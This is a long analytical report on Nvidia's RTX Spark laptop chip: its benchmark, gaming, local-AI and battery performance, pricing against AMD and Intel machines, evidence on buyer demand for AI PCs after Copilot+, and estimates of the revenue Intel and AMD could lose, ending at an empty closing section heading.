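Timm compared RTX Spark with Apple's M5 and M6 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite. TweakPC's summary describes RTX Spark's cores as two to three generations old and clearly behind these rivals in single-core speed. In ordinary processor tests, such as compressing files, the chip ranked in the upper middle of the field.

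This result is only partly reassuring for Intel and AMD, because Apple and Qualcomm also beat them. In June, Notebookcheck published single-core scores from Geekbench, a common processor test. Apple's M5 Pro scored 4,295, Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 scored 3,826, and Intel's Core Ultra 9 290HX Plus scored 3,147, which is 27% below Apple's chip. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Two variants of Nvidia's RTX Spark show up on Geekbench* reported leaked scores that put the 20-core version ahead of most x86 laptop chips in both single-core and multi-core tests.

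Other early results also place it near the x86 chips.

- In Cinebench 2026, which renders an image on the processor cores, a prototype scored 5,771 with all cores and 540 with one. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia RTX Spark Arm chip surfaces in first Cinebench 2026 leak* placed it about level with the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and Core Ultra X9 388H.
- In a test that compiles software, it beat the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 but lost to Intel's Core Ultra 9 285HX, a power-hungry chip for large laptops, as Sohail, in *RTX Spark Gives Decent First Impression Of Its Performance In Developer Workloads*, reported.

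These scores leaked from unfinished machines, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but they are consistent with the finished product's place in the upper middle of Timm's tests. Someone with a fast Intel or AMD laptop has no strong reason to switch for the processor cores, or to avoid them if the programs are native.

#### Games

MySmartPrice's *Hands-On with Gaming on NVIDIA’s RTX Spark Laptops at Computex 2026* reported Nvidia's claim in June that the graphics would perform at around RTX 5070 level and lose at most 10% to 15% under emulation. The reviews largely confirmed that the graphics were around the level of the laptop RTX 5070. RTX Spark fell behind in games that depended heavily on the processor cores, such as *Gears of War: E-Day*, where the cores couldn't supply the graphics processor with work fast enough.

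People often confuse the two products named RTX 5070, a desktop card and a laptop chip. The desktop card has 6,144 graphics cores, the same number as RTX Spark, while the laptop chip has 4,608. RTX Spark needs a third more cores than the laptop chip to match its performance, probably because RTX Spark's memory is slower and its graphics share a power limit with the processor.

RTX Spark can outperform otherwise faster GeForce chips when a game needs more graphics memory than they have. When Timm ran *Cyberpunk 2077* at 4K, two GeForce chips with 8 GB each ran out of memory and finished behind RTX Spark, which had 30.5 GB available for graphics. Schilling raised the frame rate in *007 First Light* from 34.5 to 60.1 frames per second by increasing the graphics memory from 8 GB to 62.5 GB. But TweakPC points out that the GeForce chips would probably have won with more memory, and players can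 usually avoid the problem by choosing less detailed textures.

RTX Spark beat AMD in three of the four games Schilling tested. It averaged less than 60 frames per second in all four at the settings tested. Those frame rates are playable, but they make RTX Spark poor value for someone who mainly wants a gaming laptop.

#### Local AI

Timm's language-model tests agree well with the bandwidth calculation. With models that fit in 8 GB of graphics memory, RTX Spark was about as fast as a laptop RTX 4070, whose bandwidth is also close to 256 GB per second. With models of 14 to 31 billion parameters, the 8 GB chips slowed down because part of the model had to go into main memory, while RTX Spark kept the whole model in graphics memory.

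Schilling found a much larger gap between RTX Spark and AMD than GMKtec did. The agent task ran almost four times as fast on RTX Spark, and image generation ran seven times as fast. Both tasks depend more on calculation than on bandwidth, because an agent has to process a lot of input text and an image model does a lot of arithmetic for every parameter it reads.

Software probably accounts for some of the difference too. Both German sites warned that the machines ran the models through different software, which makes the chips themselves hard to compare. The measured times are still relevant to a purchase in October, because buyers can't use better AMD software until it exists. They are a weaker guide to what Intel and AMD will lose over several years, because AMD could close part of the gap with an update.

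#### Battery life and speed when unplugged

Nvidia promises "all-day battery life", and Microsoft claims up to 15 hours of video or 12 hours of web browsing for the Surface. Microsoft measured both figures on a preproduction machine with the screen at 150 nits, which is fairly dim for a display that can reach 2,000.

Reviewers were less enthusiastic about battery life. Chiappetta called it decent, while Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* said it "could be better" and complained of fan noise. Tom's Guide's *I broke up with my MacBook Pro for Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra* found that battery life trailed Apple's and that the laptop could get hot. TweakPC lists battery life among the weaknesses in the German tests. For RTX Spark, these reviews don't support the common expectation that an Arm laptop will last much longer than an x86 one.

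The drivers may be partly responsible. TechSpot reported in July that a prototype's idle power use rose from 7–8 watts to 12–23 watts after a driver update. Laptop batteries rarely exceed 100 watt-hours because airlines restrict larger ones. A 100 watt-hour battery lasts 12.5 hours at 8 watts but only 8.3 hours at 12 watts. Microsoft's 12 hours of browsing would not be possible at the higher rate, so the finished laptop must use less power than the updated prototype, and further driver updates might still reduce its power use.

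RTX Spark's clearer advantage, for people who work away from a power outlet, is that it hardly slows down on battery. In 20 tests Microsoft ran in August, the Surface averaged 99.6% of its plugged-in speed, with results ranging from 95.6% to 101%. These are Microsoft's own figures from pre-release hardware, but the tester of the July prototype also found identical speed on battery. Laptops with a separate graphics chip usually slow down considerably when unplugged, because the battery can't supply both chips with full power.

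### Comparing prices

In June, many articles gave an expected price range of $1,799 to $2,899 for RTX Spark laptops. The two figures came from an analyst note attributed to Morgan Stanley and referred to laptops with different chips, as Tech Times' *NVIDIA RTX Spark Brings Blackwell AI To Windows Laptops This Fall* (2026) explained. Laptops with the N1X would cost around $2,899, and those with the lesser N1 around $1,799.

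Only the N1X went on sale in October, so the starting price of $2,599 was about 10% below the estimate for that chip. Comparing it with $1,799 would wrongly suggest that Nvidia missed its price by $800. The estimate also didn't specify 24 GB of memory, and better-equipped machines cost more. For example, the Surface sells for $3,199.99 with 1 TB of storage instead of 512 GB.

European prices look higher partly because they include sales tax. ASUS's ProArt laptops with RTX Spark start at €2,999 (Brecher, *Asus ProArt P14 und P16 starten mit RTX Spark ab 2.999 Euro*). The cheapest laptop Notebookinfo lists with all 6,144 graphics cores costs €3,299, and a ProArt P16 with the full chip and 2 TB of storage costs €6,699 (*ASUS ProArt P16 H7607BA-SE041X Tests & Daten*).

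The best way to compare Nvidia's and AMD's prices is to look at machines with the same amount of memory. This is easiest with small desktops, because both companies' chips come in 128 GB models.

| When | Nvidia machine | AMD machine | AMD's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | DGX Spark, about $4,000 | GMKtec EVO-X2, $2,199 | 45% |
| March 2026 | DGX Spark, about $4,500 | HP Z2 Mini G1a, about $4,000 | 11% |

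The first pair comes from Notebookcheck's *Nvidia's $4,000 DGX Spark enters the compact AI arena* and the second from Signal65's *The NVIDIA DGX Spark Platform* (2026). The saving shrank partly because HP's business computers cost more than GMKtec's. Rising memory prices may also have contributed, since both machines need 128 GB and adding the same cost to each reduces the relative difference. Nvidia now also offers DGX Spark with 64 GB because memory has become so expensive.

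Signal65 also priced an Intel-based alternative, HP's Z2 Mini G1i, at about $4,300, nearly as much as DGX Spark. Its separate Nvidia card has 20 GB of memory, too little to hold the 35 GB model.

If AMD's machine costs 11% less, it is the better buy for generating text with a 70-billion-parameter model, since the two chips are about equally fast at that task. For generating images, Nvidia's machine is easily worth the higher price if it is close to seven times as fast. For games and ordinary programs, TweakPC concludes that x86 laptops with a separate graphics chip are clearly better value than RTX Spark.

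### How comparisons go wrong

Power limits are easy to overlook in these comparisons. Manufacturers can set RTX Spark anywhere from 45 to 80 watts, and a thin laptop at 45 watts will be slower under sustained work than a thick one with the same chip at 80. Notebookcheck reported limits of 80 and 95 watts for the prototype tested in Cinebench. TweakTown's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Cinebench score spotted, matches the Apple M3 MAX* added that the test used a hidden high-performance profile and drew about 50 watts.

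Comparing chips at unequal power can also make RTX Spark look worse than it is. A gaming laptop might give 100 watts to its graphics chip and 50 to its processor. If RTX Spark produces the same frame rate with 80 watts in total, the two will look equal on a chart of frame rates, even though RTX Spark uses just over half the power. A fair test should report power use as well as speed.

Emulation can change which chip is faster. Suppose RTX Spark scores 100 in a native program and loses 15% under emulation, while an Intel laptop scores 92. RTX Spark is then 9% faster in the native version (100/92) and 8% slower in the emulated one (85/92). Popular tests such as Cinebench and Geekbench have native Arm versions, so their scores will overstate RTX Spark's speed for someone who mostly uses older x86 programs.

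Test results for the top model are often treated as representative of the whole range. Windows Central and Tom's Hardware both tested the Surface in its top configuration, so it is misleading to quote their results alongside the $2,599 starting price, which buys a lower configuration. The smaller version of the chip has 17% fewer graphics cores, which would make little difference to how fast a language model generates text if the memory bandwidth is the same. Having less memory matters far more, because a language model that doesn't fit in memory runs much more slowly.

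Companies also choose tests that suit them. Microsoft advertises up to 5.1 times as many frames per second as a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro in the 3D program Unreal Engine. According to a footnote, the Windows laptops used frame generation, in which AI creates extra frames between those that the graphics processor renders, at a constant setting of 4X. The Mac's figure counts only rendered frames. Dividing 5.1 by 4 gives about 1.3 times as many rendered frames as the Mac, and even this lead benefits from Nvidia's upscaling, which renders each frame at a lower resolution and enlarges it.

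AMD's *Designed for the Agentic Era* reports that the company's Ryzen AI Halo desktop, which contains the Ryzen AI Max+ 395, completed an agent's task up to 34% faster than Nvidia's DGX Spark. Seven of the task's eight stages ran on the processor cores, where AMD is relatively strong, and only the writing stage ran on the graphics processor. Schilling's agent task, however, favored Nvidia by a factor of almost four. Claims about "agent performance" are too vague to compare unless the tester reports how much of the work each part of the chip did.

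Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* found that Apple was ahead on processor speed and Nvidia on graphics. That is little help to someone choosing between RTX Spark and an Intel or AMD laptop, who needs tests against x86 laptops.

### Which buyers should choose RTX Spark

RTX Spark best suits developers who build AI software for Nvidia's servers and want to test large models on a laptop. CUDA lets them run the same code on both, and 64 GB or more of memory holds models that a GeForce laptop can't. HotHardware had already suggested RTX Spark for these developers and some creative professionals in June. After testing the ProArt P16, Hardawar (2026) concluded in *ASUS ProArt P16 review* that the laptop was really meant only for "AI fanatics".

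AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 is the first chip to consider for someone who mainly wants a large model to write text and doesn't need CUDA. It holds models of similar size to those RTX Spark can hold, writes about as fast in short conversations, and runs x86 programs without emulation. RTX Spark becomes more attractive for work involving long documents or many images.

RTX Spark is a good choice for video editors and 3D artists whose scenes need more than 12 GB of graphics memory or who often work unplugged. For others, an Intel or AMD laptop with a separate Nvidia chip will do much the same work for less money. Windows Central's *ASUS’s ProArt P16 RTX Spark review* called the P16 the best RTX Spark laptop it had tested, but said it was for people who can use all of its power.

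Reviewers disagree most about people who want one laptop for several of these purposes. TechRadar's *I've been testing Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* recommended it as an all-around choice for gaming, creative work and coding on the move. Schilling thought x86 laptops usually offered ordinary buyers and gamers a better balance of speed, compatibility and price. RTX Spark may make sense for someone who would otherwise need two computers, but someone who only plays games can get the same frame rates for less.

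Office workers, students and most other laptop buyers have little reason to pay for RTX Spark. Tom's Hardware found nothing new in it for Windows users who don't run AI models. Microsoft tells customers who mostly browse the web, stream video and use office programs that its ordinary Surface Laptop may suit them better.

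## Judging whether buyers want an AI PC

RTX Spark is at its best running large AI models on the laptop itself, which hurts Intel and AMD only if many people want to do that. Microsoft tried to sell Windows PCs on their AI features under the Copilot+ PC label, which it launched in 2024 and dropped in September 2026. Few buyers seem to have chosen a PC for those features. But RTX Spark can do far more than the Copilot+ PCs could, so buyers may respond to it differently.

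### What Microsoft promised in 2024

A Copilot+ PC needed at least 16 GB of memory, 256 GB of storage and an NPU capable of 40 trillion operations a second, or 40 TOPS, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose*.

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An NPU has circuits for that and little else, and it usually works with short, 8-bit numbers, so it uses less power than the processor cores or the graphics processor would for the same job. It therefore suits small models that run for hours, such as one that blurs the background of a video call. Large models need more speed and memory. RTX Spark's graphics processor is about six times as fast as the Copilot+ minimum at 8-bit calculations.

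The promised features included webcam effects, live translation of subtitles into English from more than 40 languages, and the main attraction, Recall. Recall regularly takes screenshots and makes them searchable, so users can find a half-remembered web page by describing it. Before its release, security researchers showed that Recall kept the text from those screenshots in a file that other programs on the PC could read. This was a serious flaw because screenshots can include bank statements and private messages. Microsoft postponed Recall days before the first Copilot+ PCs went on sale in June 2024. It then encrypted the data, turned the feature off by default, and waited until April 2025 to release it generally.

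Directions on Microsoft (2026), which advises Microsoft's customers, says the effort to make Recall a reason to buy a PC stalled after the security warnings. Addressing those warnings sooner might not have saved the effort, since Engadget's writer tried Recall and didn't find it very useful.

At first, only Qualcomm's Snapdragon X chips met the Copilot+ standard for Windows laptops. Laptops with Intel and AMD chips followed in late 2024, with some AI features still in testing on them, according to Windows Central. Kuo reports in *Intel and AMD solidify AI PC positions*, using data from the market research firm CONTEXT, that Qualcomm began with 100% of Copilot+ sales in Europe, but Intel soon took first place and AMD second. CONTEXT analyst Marie-Christine Pygott attributed much of this shift to companies that depend on x86 software.

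Intel and AMD survived an earlier AI challenge from an Arm chip by matching its NPU in their own chips. Nvidia's lead should last longer, because a fast graphics processor and CUDA are much harder to match.

### How Copilot+ PCs sold

The table compares the available counts. Mercury's come from the Tom's Hardware article *Copilot PCs represent only a tiny fraction of laptop sales*, and IDC's and Omdia's come from Engadget. Those for HP come from Gibson's *AI PC momentum accelerates* (2026), and the rest come from Canalys and from CONTEXT's *AI PC Momentum Builds as Windows 10 Deadline Drives Strong Notebook* (2025).

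| Period | Counted by | PCs with any NPU | PCs meeting the Copilot+ standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | Mercury, laptops | 36% | under 10% |
| Q3 2024 | Canalys, all PCs | 20% | – |
| Q1 2025 | IDC, all PCs | – | 1.9% |
| July–August 2025 | CONTEXT, laptops in Europe | 39–40% | about 6% |
| Q3 2025 | Omdia, all PCs | 42.5% | – |
| August–October 2026 | HP, its own PCs | nearly 60% | – |

CONTEXT reported that Copilot+ PCs made up 15% of laptops with an NPU, and 15% of 39–40% is about 6% of all laptops.

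The drop in the last column between 2024 and early 2025 may not reflect a collapse in Copilot+ sales. Mercury's figure is only an upper limit and leaves out desktops, very few of which met the standard. Dean McCarron of Mercury warned Tom's Hardware that the figure was highly uncertain.

Microsoft's higher figure for Copilot+ PCs may well reflect the same modest sales as IDC's. Microsoft said they made up 15% of premium PCs sold in the 2024 holiday season. If premium machines were 15% of all PCs sold, Copilot+ PCs would be about 2.3% of the total. IDC put them at 2.3% of Windows PCs in the following quarter. James Howell, who runs Windows marketing, told Engadget that this was the fastest adoption of a new hardware category he had seen, but gave no newer numbers.

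The Copilot+ PC label disappeared gradually. At a Qualcomm event in September 2026, Microsoft and Qualcomm confirmed that they no longer use it for new devices, according to TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026). Some of Microsoft's latest Surface computers have only 8 GB of memory, too little to qualify for the label. Counterpoint Research expected a growing share of new laptops to meet the Copilot+ standard in 2026, so even a high Copilot+ share would now be weak evidence that people want the features.

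### Why AI PC sales can rise without demand for AI

Market researchers generally count a PC as an AI PC if it has an NPU. Canalys's definition covers any desktop or laptop with a part dedicated to AI work, so it includes every Arm-based Mac. If only PCs with an NPU count, a gaming desktop with a fast Nvidia graphics card may not qualify, although it can run much larger models than a thin laptop that does qualify.

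The number of PCs with an NPU, the number that meet Microsoft's standard and the number that people bought because of AI are therefore very different, and news reports often mix them up. Canalys, for instance, said that AI-capable PCs were 20% of shipments in the third quarter of 2024 and that 53% of those ran Windows, but Tom's Hardware wrote that AI-capable PCs had reached 53% of shipments. The unit counts confirm the lower figure. Canalys counted 13.3 million AI-capable PCs, so about 7 million ran Windows. Carter (2024) reports from the same data that these were 12% of all Windows PCs, which implies about 59 million Windows PCs in the quarter. If 13.3 million had been 53% of shipments, the whole market would have been only 25 million PCs, fewer than the Windows PCs alone.

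The number of PCs sold with an NPU is weak evidence of how many buyers want an AI PC. AI PCs made up 25% of HP's sales in mid-2025, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *How many AI PCs are actually being shipped?* (2025), and nearly 60% about a year later. That share could have risen even if, in both years, 3% of HP's customers insisted on an AI PC and the other 97% didn't care.

- In 2025, 23% of the PCs that the indifferent customers bought happened to have an NPU. The AI PC share was 3% + (97% × 23%) = 25%.
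- In 2026, 59% of them did, because HP had put newer chips in more of its range. The share was 3% + (97% × 59%) = 60%.

The AI PC share more than doubles even though nobody has become more interested in AI. The totals could be the same if 10% of customers had insisted on an AI PC, so HP's shipments alone can't show how many did.

Falling sales of cheap PCs can raise the AI PC share too. HP sold 16% fewer PCs in the second quarter of 2026 because PC makers were giving scarce memory to expensive models, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026). If HP had sold 100 PCs, including 25 AI PCs, and then sold 16 fewer ordinary machines, the AI PC share would have risen from 25% to 30% (25 / 84) with no increase in AI PC sales. This effect accounts for only a small part of HP's increase, and new chips probably explain most of the rest.

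#### Evidence about why people bought

Windows 10 lost its regular support in October 2025, and many companies had to replace PCs that couldn't run Windows 11. Blanchard (2025), in *Don't Expect an Acceleration in the Rate of AI PC Adoption*, called this need the main reason companies bought AI PCs that year, ahead of anything the AI hardware could do. Omdia analyst Kieren Jessop similarly told Engadget that buyers in general go to buy a computer, and "that device just so happens to have an NPU".

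A sudden jump in Europe supports this explanation. In March 2025, AI PCs went from 39% to 50% of laptops sold through European distributors in a single week, according to Channelweb's *AI PCs surge to 50 per cent share of notebook sales*. By the summer, their share had fallen back to 39–40%. CONTEXT attributed the jump mainly to better supply and temporary price cuts. The share rose and fell too quickly to be explained by a change in how many people wanted local AI.

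At the CES trade show in January 2026, Dell's head of product, Kevin Terwilliger, said consumers are "not buying based on AI" and that AI probably confuses them, according to PC Gamer's *Dell's CES 2026 chat was the most pleasingly un-AI briefing I've had*. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, spoke of an "un-met promise of AI". Every product Dell announced there still had an NPU, so Dell was adding to the AI PC count even though it said AI wasn't why consumers were buying.

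On Intel's April 2025 earnings call, Michelle Johnston Holthaus, who then ran its products business, said PC makers were asking for older chips to keep PC prices down. One of those chips, Raptor Lake, has no NPU. The requests show that many buyers preferred a lower price, but not that they disliked AI features.

Some surveys found strong demand, but companies that sell AI PCs paid for those surveys. Dell and AMD commissioned Forrester's *Why Growing Organizations Are Rethinking The Role Of Laptops*, a survey of 491 people at smaller businesses, which found that AI workloads had become the top reason for replacing computers. Qualcomm sponsored Mainelli's *Don't fall behind* (2026), in which 75% of the American organizations surveyed expected to have deployed Copilot+-class PCs by 2026. That figure counts first deployments, so it would include a company trying out ten laptops.

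When Canalys surveyed companies that resell PCs to businesses in the spring of 2025, only a third considered AI capabilities important in purchasing decisions, according to TechRadar's *AI PCs are here*. Resellers have reason to talk up an expensive new product, which makes the low figure more believable.

Purchases are better evidence of demand than survey answers. *Supply Chain Threatens the Rise of AI PC in 2026*, from the business technology research firm TBR, found that many companies refused to pay 10% to 20% more for an AI PC in 2025, so chip suppliers had to offer larger discounts and rebates to close the gap. TBR expected the AI PC share to keep growing in 2026 mainly because of which chips were available and what manufacturers chose to promote.

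### Whether RTX Spark is different

Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Tseng gives a reason to treat the Copilot+ record as a poor guide to demand for AI PCs. If earlier AI PCs did most of their AI work in the cloud, their buyers got little for the extra money. According to Tseng, whom Savov quotes, Nvidia's case is that a PC deserves the name only if agents can work on the machine itself, without the cloud.

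The AI features that Microsoft announced for Windows in October 2025 made little use of the NPU that Copilot+ owners had paid for. The voice assistant and the feature that lets it see the screen both ran in the cloud, Engadget reported. Only one new feature needed an NPU, a small addition that sent Zoom invitations to email addresses on the screen.

RTX Spark also avoids one of the NPU's problems. According to IDC's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Are Betting the Future of the PC Is Agents* (2026), few developers wrote programs for NPUs, whereas much AI software already uses CUDA. IDC noticed that Nvidia and Microsoft hardly mentioned the NPU or the Copilot+ label at the launch.

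Intel and AMD lose sales only if people want agents, want them to run on their own PC, and will pay for a PC that can do it. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of PC buyers want an agent, a fifth of those want it to run locally, and a fifth of *those* will pay RTX Spark prices. The market is then 50% × 20% × 20%, or 2% of buyers. With about 61 million PC processors shipped in a quarter, that is 1.2 million machines, some of which AMD or Apple would supply. So agents could be popular while few people buy expensive laptops to run them. If two of the three percentages doubled, the market would be 8%, which would be a serious problem for Intel and AMD.

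### Do people want agents?

Many people already use AI, and programmers pay for agents that write code. The claim that ordinary PC owners want software that acts for them all day is harder to support. Huang compares the future PC to R2-D2, the helpful robot in *Star Wars*, and Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, has declared 2026 "the year of the agent". Both men's companies sell chips for running agents, so their confidence is weak evidence of what buyers want.

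Microsoft's Recall is a discouraging precedent for AI agents. It only recorded what was on the screen, and people still worried about who might see the record. An agent that answers email or moves files needs similar access, plus permission to change things. People who refused to let Recall save screenshots may not want an agent reading their inbox either, although running the agent locally would keep more of the data on the PC.

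Companies also worry that an agent could do damage across thousands of PCs. IDC says IT departments won't accept agents on company machines without strict controls. Nvidia and Microsoft have responded with OpenShell, software that lets an administrator decide what an agent can access. It can send sensitive requests to a model on the PC and remove identifying details from anything that goes to the cloud. In June, IDC considered the approach sensible but unproven.

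### Do they want them on their own PC?

Privacy and cost are the main reasons to run an agent locally. Law firms, banks and hospitals may prefer not to send documents to an outside company. A model that runs on the PC also has no usage fee, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calls "unmetered intelligence". IDC thinks cost matters most, because agents that work all day use an enormous number of tokens.

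The savings from running a model locally depend mostly on the price of the cloud model it replaces. OpenAI's small GPT-OSS 20B model generated 60 tokens a second on Nvidia's GB10, which would come to about 1.7 million tokens in an eight-hour day. If a cloud company charged $0.50 per million tokens, the same output would cost 86 cents a day, or $216 over 250 working days. A buyer who paid $1,000 extra for an RTX Spark laptop would need more than four and a half years to recover that money. At $5 per million, the buyer would recover it in less than six months.

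Cloud bills also include the text an agent reads, which can be much longer than what it writes, so the savings would cover the laptop's price sooner if the agent works through long documents. Electricity adds only about ten cents a day to the local cost. The bigger problem is that a cloud company charging $5 is probably offering a better model than GPT-OSS 20B, while small open models are cheap to rent. A fair comparison uses the cheapest cloud model that does the job equally well, and it favors the cloud for anyone who uses an agent for only an hour or so a day.

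Quality also favors the cloud. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer their best models through their own data centers, and IDC expects the models that people can download to keep trailing them. Futurum (2025), a technology research firm, found that most PC buyers were satisfied with AI assistants they could open in a browser. Agents have become more capable since that report came out in July 2025, but people can use a better cloud agent just as easily on an old Intel laptop.

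Many users may end up using both cloud and local AI. Thurrott's *Hybrid AI Agents, Orchestration, and the Real Reason Microsoft is Fixing Windows* describes Microsoft's plan as agents that split their work between the cloud and smaller agents on the PC. This would give people a reason to want local AI, but they might not need an Nvidia chip for it. If the PC handles only simple jobs, a small model is enough, and many Intel and AMD laptops can run one.

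Companies are the most promising customers for local AI. UBS analyst David Vogt, cited by TechSpot, says they account for about 75% of PC sales by volume, and he expects some to consider keeping sensitive AI work on their own premises. Forrester's *Microsoft Build 2026* advises companies to evaluate hardware for this. But a bank, for example, could do it with one powerful server in its own building, which hundreds of employees could share using the laptops they already have. Companies are also the buyers most attached to x86. In 2025 Gartner expected x86 machines running Windows to make up 71% of AI laptops sold to businesses.

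### Will they pay for it?

Price is the most discouraging part of the Copilot+ record. Briefly's *Microsoft insists Copilot+ PCs are 'empowering the future'*, which excerpts an article from The Register, says business buyers objected to average prices 57% higher and to the lack of any program that justified the difference. A company that wouldn't pay 20% more for a $1,000 laptop was refusing to spend an extra $200, and the cheapest RTX Spark laptop would require an extra $1,599.

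Models above $2,000 brought in 24.9% of AI PC revenue in the last quarter of 2024, according to Futurum's *Global Q4 2024 Data Signals Strong AI PC Adoption but Measured Enthusiasm* (2025). The release describes one in four buyers as looking for premium performance, but these models' share of buyers was smaller than their share of revenue because they sell for more. If the average prices were $2,800 for these models, $1,400 for those between $1,000 and $2,000, and $800 for the rest, Futurum's revenue figures would imply about 1.1 million expensive machines out of 8.6 million, or one buyer in eight. Many of those machines were workstations for engineers and other professionals, who may need a fast PC for reasons unrelated to AI.

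Recent spending is also easy to misinterpret. HP's PC revenue rose 18% in the quarter when its unit sales fell 16%, so revenue per PC rose about 40% (1.18 / 0.84). Buyers spent some of that money on AI PCs, but memory had also become more expensive and HP was selling fewer cheap models. People who need a new computer may pay more because they have no cheaper choice.

IDC expects developers and creative professionals to be the main buyers of the most expensive RTX Spark machines, since they already know what they would do with a local model. This market is plausible and overlaps with the buyers of Intel and AMD's most profitable laptop chips, but there is little evidence of demand beyond it.

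Sales by memory size would help show whether that is changing. A buyer who pays extra for 64 or 128 GB probably has a use for it, such as large AI models or heavy video and 3D work. Someone who buys the 24 GB version may just want a fast, attractive laptop. If most RTX Spark sales are 24 GB machines, counting them all as demand for local AI would repeat the mistake people made with the NPU.

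## Estimating what Intel and AMD could lose

If Nvidia sold 3 million RTX Spark machines a year, Intel might lose about $525 million in annual revenue, less than 2% of its PC chip revenue. Intel could lose about six times as much in 2027 because the PC market is shrinking, which it blames mainly on a memory shortage. RTX Spark could cause a comparable loss only if Nvidia sold tens of millions of machines a year, which would require much cheaper versions.

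### How much of their revenue comes from PCs

Intel's client group brought in $8.1 billion of the company's $16.5 billion third-quarter revenue (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*). PC chips brought in $2.9 billion of AMD's $13.4 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). The year-earlier percentages in the table are calculated from the growth rates in the same results.

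| Third quarter of 2026 | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $16.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Revenue from PC chips | $8.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| PC chips as a share of the total | 49% | 22% |
| The same share a year earlier | about 62% | about 30% |
| Data-center revenue | $7.3 billion | $8.5 billion |

Intel's 49% is an upper limit. The group's full name is Client Computing and Physical AI, and "physical AI" is the industry's term for AI in robots and other machines. RTX Spark laptops don't compete with those products.

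AMD reports its PC chips together with its gaming products, which include its console chips. The combined segment brought in $3.7 billion in the quarter, or 28% of AMD's revenue, and shrank by 8% from a year earlier. Gaming revenue fell 40%, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026), while PC chip revenue rose 7%. The segment's total is therefore a misleading measure of AMD's PC chip sales.

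Intel's segment revenues also can't simply be added together, because Intel Foundry, which runs the company's factories, sells mainly to the rest of Intel. Foundry had revenue of $6.7 billion, and adding that to the client and data-center figures gives $22.1 billion, far more than Intel's total. Martin (2026), in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*, reports $6.3 billion of internal transactions, so only about $0.4 billion of Foundry's revenue came from outside customers.

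Intel also has more to lose than AMD because it owns factories, which cost nearly as much to run half empty as full. If Intel needs fewer PC chips, its Foundry business has few outside orders to fill the gap. AMD pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make its chips, so it can order fewer if sales fall.

This matters less than usual at the moment because Intel can't make enough Xeon server processors to meet demand. Where the same production lines can make both PC and server chips, a lost PC sale frees capacity for a server chip. But the switch takes months and helps only while the shortage lasts.

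AMD's PC business makes up an even smaller share of its profit than of its revenue. Client and gaming together earned $573 million in the third quarter, about 15% of AMD's operating profit before special items. That was a third less than the $867 million they earned a year earlier, and the drop came before RTX Spark PCs went on sale.

Rapid data-center growth is making both companies less dependent on PCs. AMD forecasts revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*. If its PC revenue stayed at $2.9 billion, PCs' share of its total revenue would drop to 17%. The headline refers to total revenue, and Intel still earns almost three times as much as AMD from PC chips.

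### A scenario for lost sales

A simple estimate of Intel's loss needs four inputs.

1. Nvidia sells 3 million RTX Spark machines a year. This is an assumption. It equals about 1.2% of the x86 client processors shipped in a year, at Jon Peddie Research's third-quarter rate of 60.8 million a quarter.
2. For 70% of those machines, the buyer would otherwise have chosen an Intel PC. This is also an assumption. Intel has about 70% of x86 PC chips, but some RTX Spark buyers would have bought a Mac, so the true figure is probably lower.
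3. Intel would have received $250 for each chip. This is an assumption too, but it can be compared with Intel's results. Dividing $8.1 billion by roughly 42.6 million chips (70% of 60.8 million) gives $190 a chip, which is somewhat too high because the client group sells other things as well. RTX Spark competes with expensive laptops, so a figure above the average makes sense.
4. Intel's client group takes $32.4 billion a year. This is the reported third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

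The loss is 3 million × 70% × $250 = $525 million a year, or 1.6% of Intel's client revenue and 0.8% of its total revenue at the same rate.

Intel would lose less profit than revenue, because it wouldn't have to make the chips it didn't sell. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 43% in the third quarter. Much of that cost is for factories that Intel has to pay for anyway, so each lost dollar of revenue may reduce profit by more than 43 cents. Assuming a reduction of 60 cents, Intel would lose $315 million a year in profit before tax.

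#### Changing the inputs

| Case | RTX Spark machines a year | Replacing an Intel PC | Price of the Intel chip | Intel's lost revenue | Share of client revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start | 1 million | 50% | $250 | $125 million | 0.4% |
| Basic scenario | 3 million | 70% | $250 | $525 million | 1.6% |
| More expensive chips | 3 million | 70% | $400 | $840 million | 2.6% |
| Cheaper versions succeed | 20 million | 70% | $150 | $2.1 billion | 6.5% |

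The number of machines sold matters most because it is the least certain input. Estimates of the chip price might differ by a factor of two or three, but it is conceivable that either 1 million or 20 million machines will be sold over the next several years.

The inputs also depend on each other. Nvidia can't sell 20 million laptops a year at $2,599, so the last case assumes cheaper versions. Those would mostly replace laptops with cheaper Intel chips, so that row uses a chip price of $150. Combining 20 million machines with a $400 chip would give a loss of $5.6 billion, but it would assume that people buy 20 million very expensive laptops a year.

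AMD's loss depends heavily on which of its chips RTX Spark replaces. If 15% of the 3 million buyers would have chosen a PC with a $250 AMD chip, AMD would lose about $113 million a year, or 0.2% of its total revenue. But the closest x86 rival to RTX Spark is AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395. If 30% of the buyers would have chosen that chip, at $500 each to AMD, the loss would be $450 million a year, or 0.8% of revenue, the same percentage as Intel's in the basic scenario. Intel is clearly more exposed than AMD to a broad loss of PC sales, but it may not be more exposed to the first generation of RTX Spark.

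#### The case for a faster loss

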